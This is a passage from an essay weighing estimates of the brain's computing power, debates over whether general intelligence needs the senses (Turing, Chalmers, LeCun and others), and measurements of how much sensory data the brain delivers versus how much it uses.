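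Arithmetic is only part of the load, however. Moravec assumed one byte of memory for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 10¹⁴ bytes. A V100 holds at most 32 billion bytes, so storage alone would take more than 3,000 cards. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network on the scale of the brain, he had no room for its 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths, so his program had to regenerate the network's anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith deliberately set memory and bandwidth aside. He also left out training, which can take vastly more computation than running the finished system. His conclusion therefore supports the claim that computers can handle the arithmetic of running such a system, but leaves open whether they can handle the training.

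### How much one neuron computes

The main objection to these estimates is that they treat neurons as too simple. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (preprint 2020, journal article 2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London tested how large an artificial network has to be to mimic one neuron. They fed random synaptic input to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex, and trained networks to predict its output from the same input. To predict its spikes to the millisecond, they needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each.

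Most of the difficulty came from one kind of receptor, the NMDA receptor, whose effect depends on the voltage already present in that part of the cell. It lets inputs interact on the dendrites, the branches that collect a neuron's signals, before they reach the cell body. When the researchers removed its contribution from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the researchers' own centre in Jerusalem, equates one cortical neuron with 600 to 900 of the simple units used in artificial networks.

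Carlsmith scaled this up to a whole brain. The seven-layer network does about 10 million multiplications, each with an addition, for every millisecond it simulates. That comes to 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10²¹ for 100 billion of them. The arithmetic alone would need 20 million V100s, which would cost about $200 billion at 2020 prices. If every neuron requires that much computation, the pessimists are right about the cost, at least for a machine that copies the brain neuron by neuron.

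However, Beniaguev and colleagues treated the size of their network as an upper bound and thought a smaller one might do. They also required very precise predictions of both spikes and voltage, and it is still uncertain how much of that precision the brain uses. In its summary, ELSC likewise leaves to future work the question of which of the neuron's abilities the brain uses. Predicting something can also take far more computation than the thing itself performs. For example, forecasting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, even though nobody could use the hurricane to do a supercomputer's work.

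Another argument is that modeling dendrites should add little computation. Suppose a simple model neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies a more complicated step that takes ten operations, for a total of 1,010. Now divide the inputs among ten branches, each of which adds up its own 100 and applies a similar step before passing the result to the cell body. The total rises only to 1,120. A tree cannot have more branches than inputs, so the total can grow at most about elevenfold. The argument is weaker if the branches need updating every millisecond while spikes arrive only about once a second at each synapse. Carlsmith found that 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could then multiply his estimate by a similar factor. That would raise it from 10¹⁵ to as much as 10¹⁸, which is large but still far below 10²¹.

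As a direct test, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a single biological neuron a task that their seven-layer network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that simple models miss much useful computation. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser on Carlsmith's report, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it. Without such a result, the study shows only that a detailed model of a neuron is hard to imitate exactly, not that a machine must imitate it to see or think.

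The table gives each estimate for a whole brain, in operations per second.

| Estimate | Operations per second | What it counts | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz | 10¹⁸ | Updating every synapse 100 times a second | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ by his own margin |
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | Finding edges and movement, scaled up from the retina by volume | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ with other scaling factors |
| Carlsmith, mechanistic method | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Spikes arriving at synapses, firing decisions and learning | Higher if synapses need constant updating, lower if groups of neurons are redundant |
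| Carlsmith, from retina networks | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | Predicting the retina's spikes, scaled up to the brain | The networks may be far larger than necessary |
| Beniaguev and colleagues, scaled up by Carlsmith | 2 × 10²¹ | Predicting the output of a detailed model of every neuron | A smaller network may do, and the brain may not use all this detail |

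## Two views on whether general intelligence needs the senses

If general intelligence does not need the senses, a machine could skip much of the computation behind these estimates. The dispute over premise 4 is older than any of the estimates. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, discussed it when the computer he worked with in Manchester could store only about 165,000 bits.

### Turing's blind opponent

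In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in another room and tries to work out which is which. Turing liked the game because it separates people's intellectual abilities from their physical ones. The interrogator cannot see, touch or hear the players, so a machine without eyes is at a disadvantage only when the conversation turns to things that people have seen.

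Estimates of the brain's storage capacity then ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing favoured the lower values. He believed that only a very small fraction is used for the higher kinds of thinking, and that most of the rest probably stores visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ bits to play the imitation game well, "at any rate against a blind man". That is 125 million bytes, or half of what he took to be the content of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He presumably specified a blind opponent because an interrogator with few or no visual memories could not expose the machine by asking about them.

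Turing thought the hard part would be writing the program, not making the computer fast enough. The computer parts most like nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. But he could write only about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to produce 10⁹ digits. He therefore suggested writing a much simpler program, more like the mind of a child, and educating it.

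This pupil would have no legs and possibly no eyes. Turing was not too worried about this, because Helen Keller, the deafblind American writer, had shown that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. But he wanted the teacher to send more than rewards and punishments, because each of those gives the pupil only about one piece of information. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing its words, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows before knowing it.

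Keller's education suggests that a pupil can learn without sight or hearing, but not that a pupil can learn without any senses. She could still touch, smell, taste and feel her own body, and she had been able to see and hear as an infant.

Turing's figure of 10⁹ bits is a guess, and he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. By one estimate from 2024, a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next word or part of a word, is trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which is 160,000 times Turing's figure. This does not refute him, because his figure is for what the finished machine has to store, which may be much less than it has to read. But teaching machines to converse has taken far more text than his comparison with an encyclopaedia would suggest.

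Turing was less committed to bodiless machines than the 1950 paper suggests. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, describes a 1948 report in which Turing considered replacing every part of a person with machinery, including television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers and wheels. The robot's brain would be immense, so it would stay in one place and control the body from a distance. Turing called this probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but he rejected it because it would be too slow and impractical, and because the robot would still have no contact with food, sex or sport.

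Turing proposed finding out what a brain could do "more or less without a body". He listed five fields to try: games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He was doubtful about learning languages because he feared it might depend too much on sense organs and movement. So he preferred a bodiless machine mainly because it was more practical. The 1950 paper ends by recommending two approaches at once. Some researchers should start with an abstract activity such as chess, while others should give a machine the best sense organs available and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them.

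### Could anything think without senses?

Turing treated the matter as an engineering problem. The philosopher David Chalmers (2024) asks whether a thinker without senses is possible at all in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the text of a January 2023 address. He argues against what he calls the sense-thought thesis, that nothing can think unless it can sense or was once able to.

Chalmers thinks it very likely that a person born with no working senses, including bodily senses, would never develop the ability to think. But his claim is about every possible thinker, including machines. Even Aristotle and Aquinas, who tied human thought closely to the senses, made an exception for angels.

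He imagines a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense and does not even have mental images. To be fair to the other side, he counts a great deal as sensing: input from the outside world, sensory experience, or a picture-like representation is each enough on its own. The argument has three steps:

1. People can conceive of a machine with no input that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers.
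2. If something seems conceivable, it is reasonable to accept that it is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.
3. None of the reasons that philosophers and psychologists have offered is good enough.

The third step needs the most support. One possible reason to accept it is that every concept consists partly of sensory experience. Chalmers finds that plausible for the concept *red* but not for the concept *two*. Another is that thoughts get their content from the thinker's surroundings. A thinker may well need some connection with water to have the concept *water*, but it is hard to see what connection the concept *plus* would require. He responds similarly to the views that all thinking involves tools, the body or action. In each case he accepts that some thinking does, but finds little support for the claim that all of it must.

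The second step is easier to dispute, because people can imagine things that turn out to be impossible. Chalmers concedes that scientists might discover a hidden essence of thinking that depends on the senses. A machine without senses would then only be doing something similar to thinking, which he calls "schminking". He replies that a machine that schminks would be on a par with a person who thinks. That reply is enough here, because general intelligence consists of reasoning, learning and solving problems, whether or not the process counts as thinking.

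According to Chalmers, a pure thinker could think about itself, logic, causes and laws, as well as numbers. It could wonder whether something outside it causes its thoughts, and it could form scientific hypotheses that describe the world as a pattern of related quantities. But it could not fully grasp *red*, *loud* or *painful*, or what it is to walk or dance. It could understand the mathematics of space, but perhaps not space as people perceive it.

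Adding language makes up for some of this. If the thinker could receive and send text, as a language model does, it could learn about Barack Obama from what others say, much as people who have never met him do. Chalmers argues that the words themselves connect the thinker to Obama, because he is one of the causes of people's using his name. The thinker would still only partly understand *red*, like Mary, a scientist in a well-known thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room.

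Chalmers shows at most that a thinker without senses could exist, and he does not explain how it would acquire its concepts. That is a weakness for anyone trying to build such a machine, which would have to get its concepts from its designers or from data. Learning concepts without senses might be impractical even if having them without senses is possible. Chalmers also does not claim that today's language models can think, only that their lack of senses does not prove they cannot.

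Chalmers also considers whether pictures would make a powerful model better at answering text questions. He expects little or no benefit, provided that the text-only model receives the same information, with the contents of every picture written out. That condition is very demanding, because a photograph written out as a list of brightness values has at least as much data as the photograph. He is therefore claiming that the format of the data should not matter much, which leaves open whether the text people actually write contains enough information.

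### Connecting words to things

The older argument that intelligence needs the senses is about meaning. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a machine come to mean anything, which he called the symbol grounding problem. His example was a person who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unknown words, and the person never learns what things the words stand for. In Chalmers's summary, Harnad and others concluded that the symbol for red must be grounded in seeing red, and the symbol for water in sensory contact with water.

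Searle had a similar worry about machines that manipulate symbols, but if the problem is a lack of sensory grounding, connecting the machine to the world might solve it. Psychologists and linguists have since applied the same reasoning to language models. Chalmers quotes Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy, who wrote in 2023 that word meaning in both people and machines "must be grounded in perception and action".

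Chalmers's example of Obama is a partial answer. Most people have never seen a quark or Julius Caesar, yet they can talk about both because other people's words connect them to these things. A language model may be connected to things in the same way. Such connections exist only because somebody did perceive something. On this account, a community needs senses, but an individual member may not need all of them.

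Even if Harnad is right, premise 4 does not follow. His argument requires symbols to be connected to things, but it puts little constraint on how much data the connection must carry. A cheap camera that delivers a few thousand numbers a second could help a machine tell red objects from green ones. The case that computers cannot handle the sensory stream needs the stronger claim that intelligence depends on a large stream.

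Brooks comes closer to that. He considers Turing's 1948 report more important than the famous 1950 paper, and in 2011 he wrote that two ideas from the report had guided his own work for twenty-five years. One is that an intelligent machine should have a body. The other, which Turing called cultural search, is that people learn largely from the people around them. Brooks observes that much of the first decade of artificial intelligence went into games, translation and mathematics, three of the fields Turing had listed for a brain without a body. By 2011, dozens of laboratories were working with robots much like the one Turing had set aside, with their brains in racks of computers elsewhere.

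That history shows that giving machines bodies became a practical approach, but not that it is the only one that can work. Cultural search also gives some support to the view that general intelligence doesn't need the senses. Brooks has in mind robots that learn from people face to face, but a machine that reads also takes in an enormous amount of human culture, though without the interaction.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of World Labs, made a more recent case in a November 2025 essay, *From Words to Worlds*. She called today's language models "wordsmiths in the dark" and argued that they lack spatial intelligence, the ability to understand and act in a three-dimensional world. In her view, this ability underlies much of human thought, including abstract thought. One of her examples is the discovery of the structure of DNA, for which James Watson and Francis Crick built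 physical models and tried ways of fitting the pieces together.

The example is good evidence that scientists reason about shapes as well as words. It is weaker evidence that they need large amounts of sensory data to do so, because the positions of the atoms in a small model fit into a short list of coordinates. Watson and Crick may have needed years of seeing and handling objects before they could use their model, but that claim about learning needs separate evidence.

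### Four years of looking

Yann LeCun argues directly from the volume of data. He won the Turing Award, often described as the Nobel Prize of computing, for work on neural networks, and was for many years chief AI scientist at Meta. He now chairs AMI Labs, which has raised more than $1 billion to develop an alternative to language models, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He therefore has a commercial interest in the argument, though he made it before leaving Meta.

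It compares a small child with a large language model:

- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds.
- The two optic nerves together carry about 2 megabytes a second, which is one byte a second for each of their roughly two million fibres.
- Multiplying the two gives about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.
- The text used to train the largest language models also comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, and would take a person some 400,000 years to read.

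LeCun told a conference in Paris that a child gets as much data from four years of looking as a machine gets from nearly everything people have written, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. Hardly any of the child's data is text, so LeCun infers that a machine trained on text alone misses most of what children learn from and will never reach human-level intelligence.

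LeCun has given very different values for the bit rate of the optic nerve. In 2024, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he put it at 20 megabytes a second. That made the child's total about 10¹⁵ bytes, roughly fifty times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text he compared it with. On another occasion, quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, he put the rate at about one megabyte a second, "give or take". The child's lead over text has since disappeared from his estimates, but his conclusion has stayed the same.

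If the two totals are equal, the number of bytes is not evidence that text is too little, so the argument has to rest on what the bytes contain. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes how babies discover gravity. Most six-month-olds have not learned that unsupported objects fall. At about eight months, a baby in a highchair will throw toy after toy on the floor and watch, and by ten months babies are fascinated by a helium balloon because it does not fall. People take such knowledge so much for granted that they may seldom write it down.

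Lex Fridman, who interviewed LeCun in 2024, objected that language is already compressed. The sentence "unsupported objects fall" takes up 24 bytes, while a baby may take in many millions of bytes watching toys fall to learn the same thing. LeCun replied that language is only a rough description of people's perceptions and mental models. Someone who imagines turning a bottle through 90 degrees does not do it in words. This reply has some merit, since the baby also learns how fast a toy falls and what happens when it hits the floor. But it also implies that a byte of text and a byte of vision are not equivalent units, which undermines the argument's original comparison.

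People learn to reason without reading for 400,000 years, so something other than text must make up the difference. LeCun thinks it is mostly observing and interacting with the world. Another candidate is evolution, which gives a baby a brain already suited to certain kinds of learning. LeCun himself describes human intelligence as highly specialised for what helped our species survive. The comparison with a child can't separate what the senses contribute from what the child inherits.

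His position also depends less on eyes and ears than the sum suggests. He told Fridman that intelligence cannot appear "without some grounding in some reality", but added that this reality could be a simulation. He thinks a machine needs to learn in an environment much richer than language.

He also dislikes the term "general intelligence", because he doesn't think humans have it. He prefers "advanced machine intelligence", by which he means the kind found in animals and humans, though not necessarily at the human level. Several of his favourite examples, such as loading a dishwasher or matching a house cat, are about perception and skilled movement. They therefore concern brain-like intelligence, for which premise 4 is nearly true by definition.

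The part of LeCun's case that does bear on general intelligence is about planning. To plan, a system needs a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of actions. By predicting the results of imagined actions, the system can search for a sequence that leads to the desired state. LeCun holds that a machine cannot build a good enough world model from words. In 2024 he said that language models could reason and plan only in a very primitive way, if at all. By 2026 he acknowledged that some systems search for solutions by producing many candidate answers and selecting the best, but he called this a very primitive form of search and no longer counted such systems as pure language models.

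### Predicting without the details

LeCun and his colleagues spent about ten years trying to teach machines about the world by having them predict the next part of a video. Prediction works for text because there are few enough possible next words for a model to give each one a probability. But even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits, and no model can list them all.

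Much of a video is also unpredictable in principle. If a camera pans across a room, a model might predict that another wall will come into view, but it cannot predict what painting hangs there or what the carpet looks like. A model that must predict every pixel blends the possibilities into a blurry image.

LeCun's remedy is to stop predicting pixels. He calls the approach a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents something, such as a picture. Training goes roughly like this:

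1. Take a picture or a piece of video, and make a copy with parts missing or altered.
2. Pass both through an encoder, a network that turns each of them into a list of numbers.
3. Have a second network, the predictor, use the numbers for the damaged copy to predict the numbers for the original.
4. Adjust both networks so that the predictions improve while the numbers still hold as much information about the input as possible.

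Without the last condition, the encoder could produce the same numbers for every picture. The predictions would then be perfect but useless, a failure engineers call collapse. With the condition, the encoder should keep only predictable information. For a falling bottle, the representation might include that the bottle will hit the floor and perhaps splash, but not where each drop will land.

LeCun and Manyika compare this to how scientists describe a gas. The gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature, and leaves out the position and speed of each molecule. Scientists couldn't measure all of those and don't need to. LeCun would like machines to have several such levels of description, with the higher ones dropping more detail to predict further ahead.

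LeCun therefore accepts premise 4, at least for intelligence that matches a person's, and rejects premise 3. He says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain, but he doesn't expect it soon. In his lecture at Brown University in April 2026, he said that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced they were on a good path. He sees a shortage of ideas as the obstacle and does not claim that computers are too slow.

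JEPA also gives a reason to doubt premise 2. The encoder still has to process the whole picture, but the system does not predict carpet textures, and it can plan with a much smaller description of the scene.

This remedy is in some tension with the argument from data. If most of the detail should be discarded, 10¹⁴ bytes greatly overstates what a child gets out of seeing. LeCun accepts that the child's data is redundant, but he considers it dense with information about how the world works. He could add that a learner has to see the same kinds of event many times to find out which details are predictable. The large volume would then affect how much work learning takes, but a machine that had finished learning might manage with far less.

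### Moravec's paradox

In a sample conversation in Turing's paper, a player takes about 30 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets the answer wrong. A computer does such a sum almost instantly. Yet computers have struggled with things that small children do without effort, such as recognising a cup and picking it up. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist who estimated the computing power of the retina, is that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

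Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has given them very efficient machinery for both. Abstract reasoning is recent and the brain is poorly equipped for it, so people find it difficult and do it slowly and badly. Seeing feels easy because the enormous amount of computation behind it goes unnoticed.

People who think intelligence doesn't need the senses can take this as good news. If seeing and moving use up most of the brain's computing power, a machine that only reasons may need very little of it. This fits Turing's guess that higher thinking takes up a small fraction of the brain's storage. Programs that play chess or solve integrals show that a machine that cannot see can have at least some intellectual skills.

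LeCun draws the opposite conclusion. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said that language models could pass the bar exam but could not learn to drive in about 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, or clear a dinner table on the first try, as a 10-year-old can. If people don't notice the largest and hardest part of intelligence, passing an exam is poor evidence that a machine is close to having all of it. He suspects that machines lack some way of learning that children and animals have.

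The paradox cannot settle the matter, because it is about how hard abilities are to build, not whether one depends on another. Perception could be very hard to build and still be unnecessary for reasoning. A chess program without eyes also proves little about general intelligence, because it can only play chess. Evidence that machines without rich sensory experience fail at unfamiliar problems unrelated to seeing or moving would help LeCun's side, while his opponents need evidence that such machines can handle a wide range of these problems.

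### What each view predicts

If Turing and Chalmers are right, people born blind should reason, learn and solve unfamiliar problems as well as sighted people, given the same opportunities. They might understand colour words differently, and they might have learnt some things later or by other routes, but any gaps should be confined to specifically visual matters. People who are both deaf and blind should be able to reach the same level too, if somebody finds a good way to communicate with them.

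LeCun's view makes different predictions about people born blind, depending on whether understanding requires the volume of data that comes through the optic nerves or interaction with a rich environment. On the first reading, they have missed nearly all of that data, so their general understanding of the world should suffer badly. On the second, they may do as well as anyone else, because they have plenty of interaction through touch, hearing and movement. Deafblind people would be a harder test of the second reading, as they have fewer ways to explore. Good reasoning in people born blind would count heavily against the argument from volume, but hardly at all against Harnad or Brooks, who do not require any particular sense. Nobody can test Chalmers's pure thinker this way, because he knows of no person who has lived without any working senses since birth.

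If the first view is right, machines trained only on text can keep improving at mathematics, science and conversation, and their remaining weaknesses should mostly involve perceiving and moving, such as judging how a surface feels or riding a bicycle. If LeCun is right, their progress should reach a limit. They should go on making mistakes about everyday physical events, and should plan poorly whenever they have to foresee the consequences of an action in a new situation. More text should help only a little, whereas learning from video or a simulated world should help a lot.

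A machine that learns from text written by people who could see, hear and touch would not prove, by succeeding, that intelligence could have arisen without senses. Its success would show that one machine can be intelligent without a sensory stream of its own, which is all that a critic of premise 4 needs. A failure could have several causes. LeCun blames the limited information in language, but he also thinks that language models search for solutions in the wrong way, and a machine with excellent cameras could have the same fault. The fairest test would compare two machines of the same design and size and give visual input to only one.

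## How much data the senses deliver and how much the brain uses

LeCun's comparison of a child with a language model depends on the bit rate of the optic nerves, but what a person sees can also be measured at other places. The light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit more than a billion bits per second, while a person typing or solving a puzzle uses about ten. Zheng and Meister (2024) worked out both rates in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, published in *Neuron*, and suggested that the ratio between them may be "the largest unexplained number in brain science". The huge stream in premise 1 still matters even if people use only ten bits a second, because the brain has to find those ten bits in it.

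### From the cones to the optic nerve

In good light, people see almost entirely with their cones, cells in the retina that turn light into a varying voltage. Zheng and Meister calculated how much information one cone can transmit:

1. The voltage has a range of about 100 millivolts and random noise of about 1 millivolt, so a cone can signal about 100 distinguishable levels. Identifying one of 100 levels takes between 6 and 7 bits.
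2. The voltage can rise and fall about 20 times a second, which allows about 40 independent values a second.
3. Together these give about 270 bits per second. The exact formula, the Shannon–Hartley theorem, is 20 × log₂(100²).

One eye has about 6 million cones, so together they can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. The rate per cone is calculated, but recordings from insects suggest it is reasonable. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* reports that in daylight a light-sensitive cell transmits just over 200 bits per second in a fruit fly and about 1,000 in a larger species.

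The 1.6 gigabits is the most that the cones could transmit if the light on each one flickered independently and as fast as a cone can follow. Light from real scenes does not flicker this way, so the cones transmit less.

The signal leaves the eye along about a million nerve fibres, which carry spikes instead of a smoothly varying voltage. Experiments on many species suggest that each spike carries about 2 bits. Strong stimulation can make the fibres fire at an average of 50 spikes a second, so Zheng and Meister put the capacity of one optic nerve at no more than 1,000,000 × 50 × 2 = 100 million bits per second. That is a sixteenth of what the cones can transmit, because circuits inside the retina compress the signal before it reaches the nerve.

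Researchers who record from the retina's output cells find lower rates. According to *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses*, one group of guinea pig cells averaged 21 bits per second, and another with more sluggish responses averaged 13. A million fibres at those rates would carry 13 to 21 million bits per second. Koch and colleagues (2006) estimate that the human optic nerve carries about 10 million. The rate also depends heavily on the stimulus. Rabbit cells that responded to simple flashes of a spot transmitted only 2 or 3 bits per second each.

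LeCun's recent estimate of 2 megabytes a second for both eyes together is 8 million bits per second for each optic nerve, close to the estimate by Koch and colleagues. His 2024 estimate of 20 megabytes a second is 80 million bits per second for each nerve, near the theoretical maximum.

Even the lower estimates may be too high, because adding up the rates of single cells counts the same information more than once if their signals overlap. *High Accuracy Decoding of Dynamical Motion from a Large Retinal Population* reconstructed the path of a moving bar from the spikes of salamander retinal cells. Accuracy improved quickly as the first cells were added, then hardly at all, so the later cells mostly repeated what the others had already signalled. A moving bar is a very simple image, however, and the signals might overlap less for a richer scene.

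Including the other senses does not seem to change the order of magnitude. *Discrete scaling and criticality in a chain of adaptive excitable integrators* (2022) gives a total of about 10 million bits per second for all the nerves that carry sensory signals to the brain.

### Ten bits per second

A fast typist copying a manuscript produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, so each character carries only about 1 bit on average, compared with nearly 5 bits if the typist used about 30 keys equally often. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits per second. Typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when copying random characters.

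Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to the task. Striking a key in 91 milliseconds or in 92 produces the same text, so the difference adds no information.

To test whether slow fingers limit the typist's rate, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, because they have to take in the whole puzzle before they start. In a record-breaking solve in 2023, Tommy Cherry studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, put on a blindfold and solved it in a little over seven more. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. Dividing by 5.5 seconds gives 11.8 bits per second, almost the same as for the typist. Meister argued in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that neither the fingers nor the voice can be the main bottleneck, because perception is about equally slow.

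The cube solver may not have been limited by having to remember what he saw, because the rate was no lower in a memory contest with a longer wait. In the contest, called Speed Cards, players must wait until five minutes after first seeing a shuffled deck before they recall its order. One champion needed to look at the cards for only 12.74 seconds. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the champion took in about 18 bits per second.

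Feats of apparently photographic memory also involve taking in information more slowly than it seems. Zheng and Meister considered an artist who draws whole cities after a helicopter flight. If he saw 1,000 buildings in 45 minutes and correctly drew each in one of 1,000 possible styles, he would have taken in 10 bits per building, or about 4 bits per second. Even allowing 100 bits per building for extra detail, the rate would be only 37 bits per second.

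Ten bits per second is a rough order of magnitude, and some activities are faster. Zheng and Meister's own survey gives 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. The recognition figure comes from a 1956 experiment in which people saw 16 line drawings for half a second, and most could identify two. If each drawing is a choice among 1,000 familiar objects, two drawings carry 20 bits, and 20 bits in half a second is 40 bits per second. The rate for speech depends on what counts as a separate choice. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) cites estimates of about 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech but only about 13 for the words.

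Zheng and Meister call the ratio between the sensory rate and the behavioural rate the sifting number. Rounding the cones' capacity down to 10⁹ bits per second and dividing by 10 gives 10⁸, so for every bit that affects behaviour, the eye can deliver about 100 million. The ratio is much smaller if one starts from the optic nerve:

| Stage | Bits per second | Multiple of the behavioural rate | Basis |
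|---|---|---|---|
| Cones of one eye | Up to 1.6 × 10⁹ | 160 million | Calculated from voltage range, noise and speed |
| One optic nerve, capacity | Up to 10⁸ | 10 million | A million fibres, 50 spikes a second, 2 bits a spike |
| One optic nerve, lower estimates | 1 to 2 × 10⁷ | 1 to 2 million | Koch and colleagues, and guinea pig recordings |
| Behaviour | About 10 | 1 | Typing, cube solving and similar tasks |

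### How the brain gets rid of the rest

Some of the reduction loses no information, because natural images are repetitive. A point in a blue sky usually has blue points around it, and most of a scene looks the same from one moment to the next. A system can leave out whatever it can predict from the rest. As a rough guide, a good-quality JPEG of a typical photograph is about a fifth the size of the uncompressed version, according to *Unifying Computing and Cognition*. JPEG also discards some fine detail, so not all of that reduction comes from repetition. Video compression and better methods can shrink the data further, but a sifting number of 10⁸ is far too large for repetition alone to explain.

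The eye also collects much less detail than people think, because resolution and colour vision fall off steeply within a few degrees of the centre of gaze. Anyone can check this by staring at one letter on a page and trying to read the letters on either side without moving their eyes. Readers typically rest their eyes on one spot for about a quarter of a second and take in only seven to nine letters. The whole scene still feels sharp because people find detail wherever they look. The steep fall-off fits Ballard's proposal that the brain processes only the central 2 per cent of the visual field in detail.

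Attention removes much of what is left. At a noisy party, a guest's ears process many frequencies at once, but the guest can follow only one conversation. The brain selects that speaker before it has divided the sound into words. People can also miss something in plain view while they concentrate on something else.

Part of this selection may happen in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives detailed visual signals directly from the retina and turns them into a map of possible targets for action. Cells in its upper layers respond to small patches of the scene, much as retinal cells do. Cells in its lower layers signal where an animal is about to turn its eyes or head, or whether it will approach or avoid an object.

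Attention is riskier than removing repetition, since whatever the brain ignores may turn out to matter. The information the brain needs also changes from moment to moment, as when a driver looks from the road to a mirror to the speedometer. Meister suggested to The Transmitter that this constant switching might be why the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in decisions, needs about a billion neurons. A machine with a movable camera and a narrow field of view could save a great deal of processing in the same way, but it would need a good way to decide where to point the camera.

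A machine might not need to be so selective, though. Zheng and Meister found no convincing explanation for why people pursue only one line of thought at a time. They note that one realistic model of decision-making uses only 2,000 simulated neurons, so hundreds of copies would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel. At 10 bits per second each, those thoughts would use 10,000 bits per second. The human limit may be an accident of how brains evolved, and if so, it is a poor guide to how much data a machine could use.

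### What a child has taken in by the age of four

LeCun's comparison depends heavily on the stage at which the data is measured. By his count, a four-year-old's optic nerves have delivered about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes in 16,000 waking hours. At 10 bits a second, the child has used 576 million bits, or 72 megabytes, in the same time. The optic nerves have therefore delivered 1.6 million times as much data as the child has used. Since 10 bits a second is the pace of skilled adults, 72 megabytes is probably too high for a young child.

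*Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) gives a number in between, based on an estimate of conscious experience. It assumes 200,000 bits for each moment of perception and 15 moments a second, or 3 million bits per second. Over the child's 16,000 hours, that would come to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes. But this method counts every moment as entirely new, even when the child is still looking at the same wall.

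Zheng and Meister think the low total is the right one for learning. They estimate that even a person who absorbed 10 bits a second day and night for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. They also consider whether people learn a great deal from what they see without being aware of it. Their test case is an experiment in which raising kittens in surroundings painted with vertical black and white stripes changed some of the wiring in their visual cortex.

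The kittens could tilt their heads, so they saw stripes at angles up to about 20 degrees either side of vertical, a range of 40 degrees compared with 180 in the ordinary world. Narrowing the range from 180 degrees to 40 takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Zheng and Meister conclude that a kitten's brain perfectly adapted to the stripes would have learned only 2 bits. They say much the same about the typical colours and the coarseness of patterns in natural scenes. These regularities are nearly the same in every part of an image, so the brain does not have to learn them separately for each part.

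The calculation measures the length of the shortest description of what the kitten learned, which can be much less than the data needed to learn it. For example, tossing a bent coin a thousand times provides up to 1,000 bits of data, but narrows the estimate of how often it lands on heads only to a range about six percentage points wide. There are about 16 such ranges between 0 and 100 per cent, so stating the right one takes about 4 bits, which is as little as 1/250 of the data used to find it.

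Image recognition shows the same difference on a much larger scale. AlexNet, a neural network that Zheng and Meister discuss in another context, learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Naming a category takes about 10 bits. The training set had about a million photographs of 1.2 million bits each, or around 10¹² bits of picture data, while the correct labels came to only 10 million bits. A better method might have needed fewer photographs, but the 10 bits in each answer would still be a poor estimate of the data needed for learning.

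The stripes are also an unusually simple example, because an animal can adjust to the angles of edges by changing one setting across the whole visual field. Learning to recognise hundreds of faces, or to predict how a wet towel will fold, probably takes far more than a few bits, even if the learner never puts the knowledge into words. Zheng and Meister accept that unconscious learning could in principle exceed 10 bits a second, but say that nobody has convincingly proposed how. The lack of a convincing proposal is a reason to be cautious about large estimates, but it doesn't show that people learn almost nothing this way.

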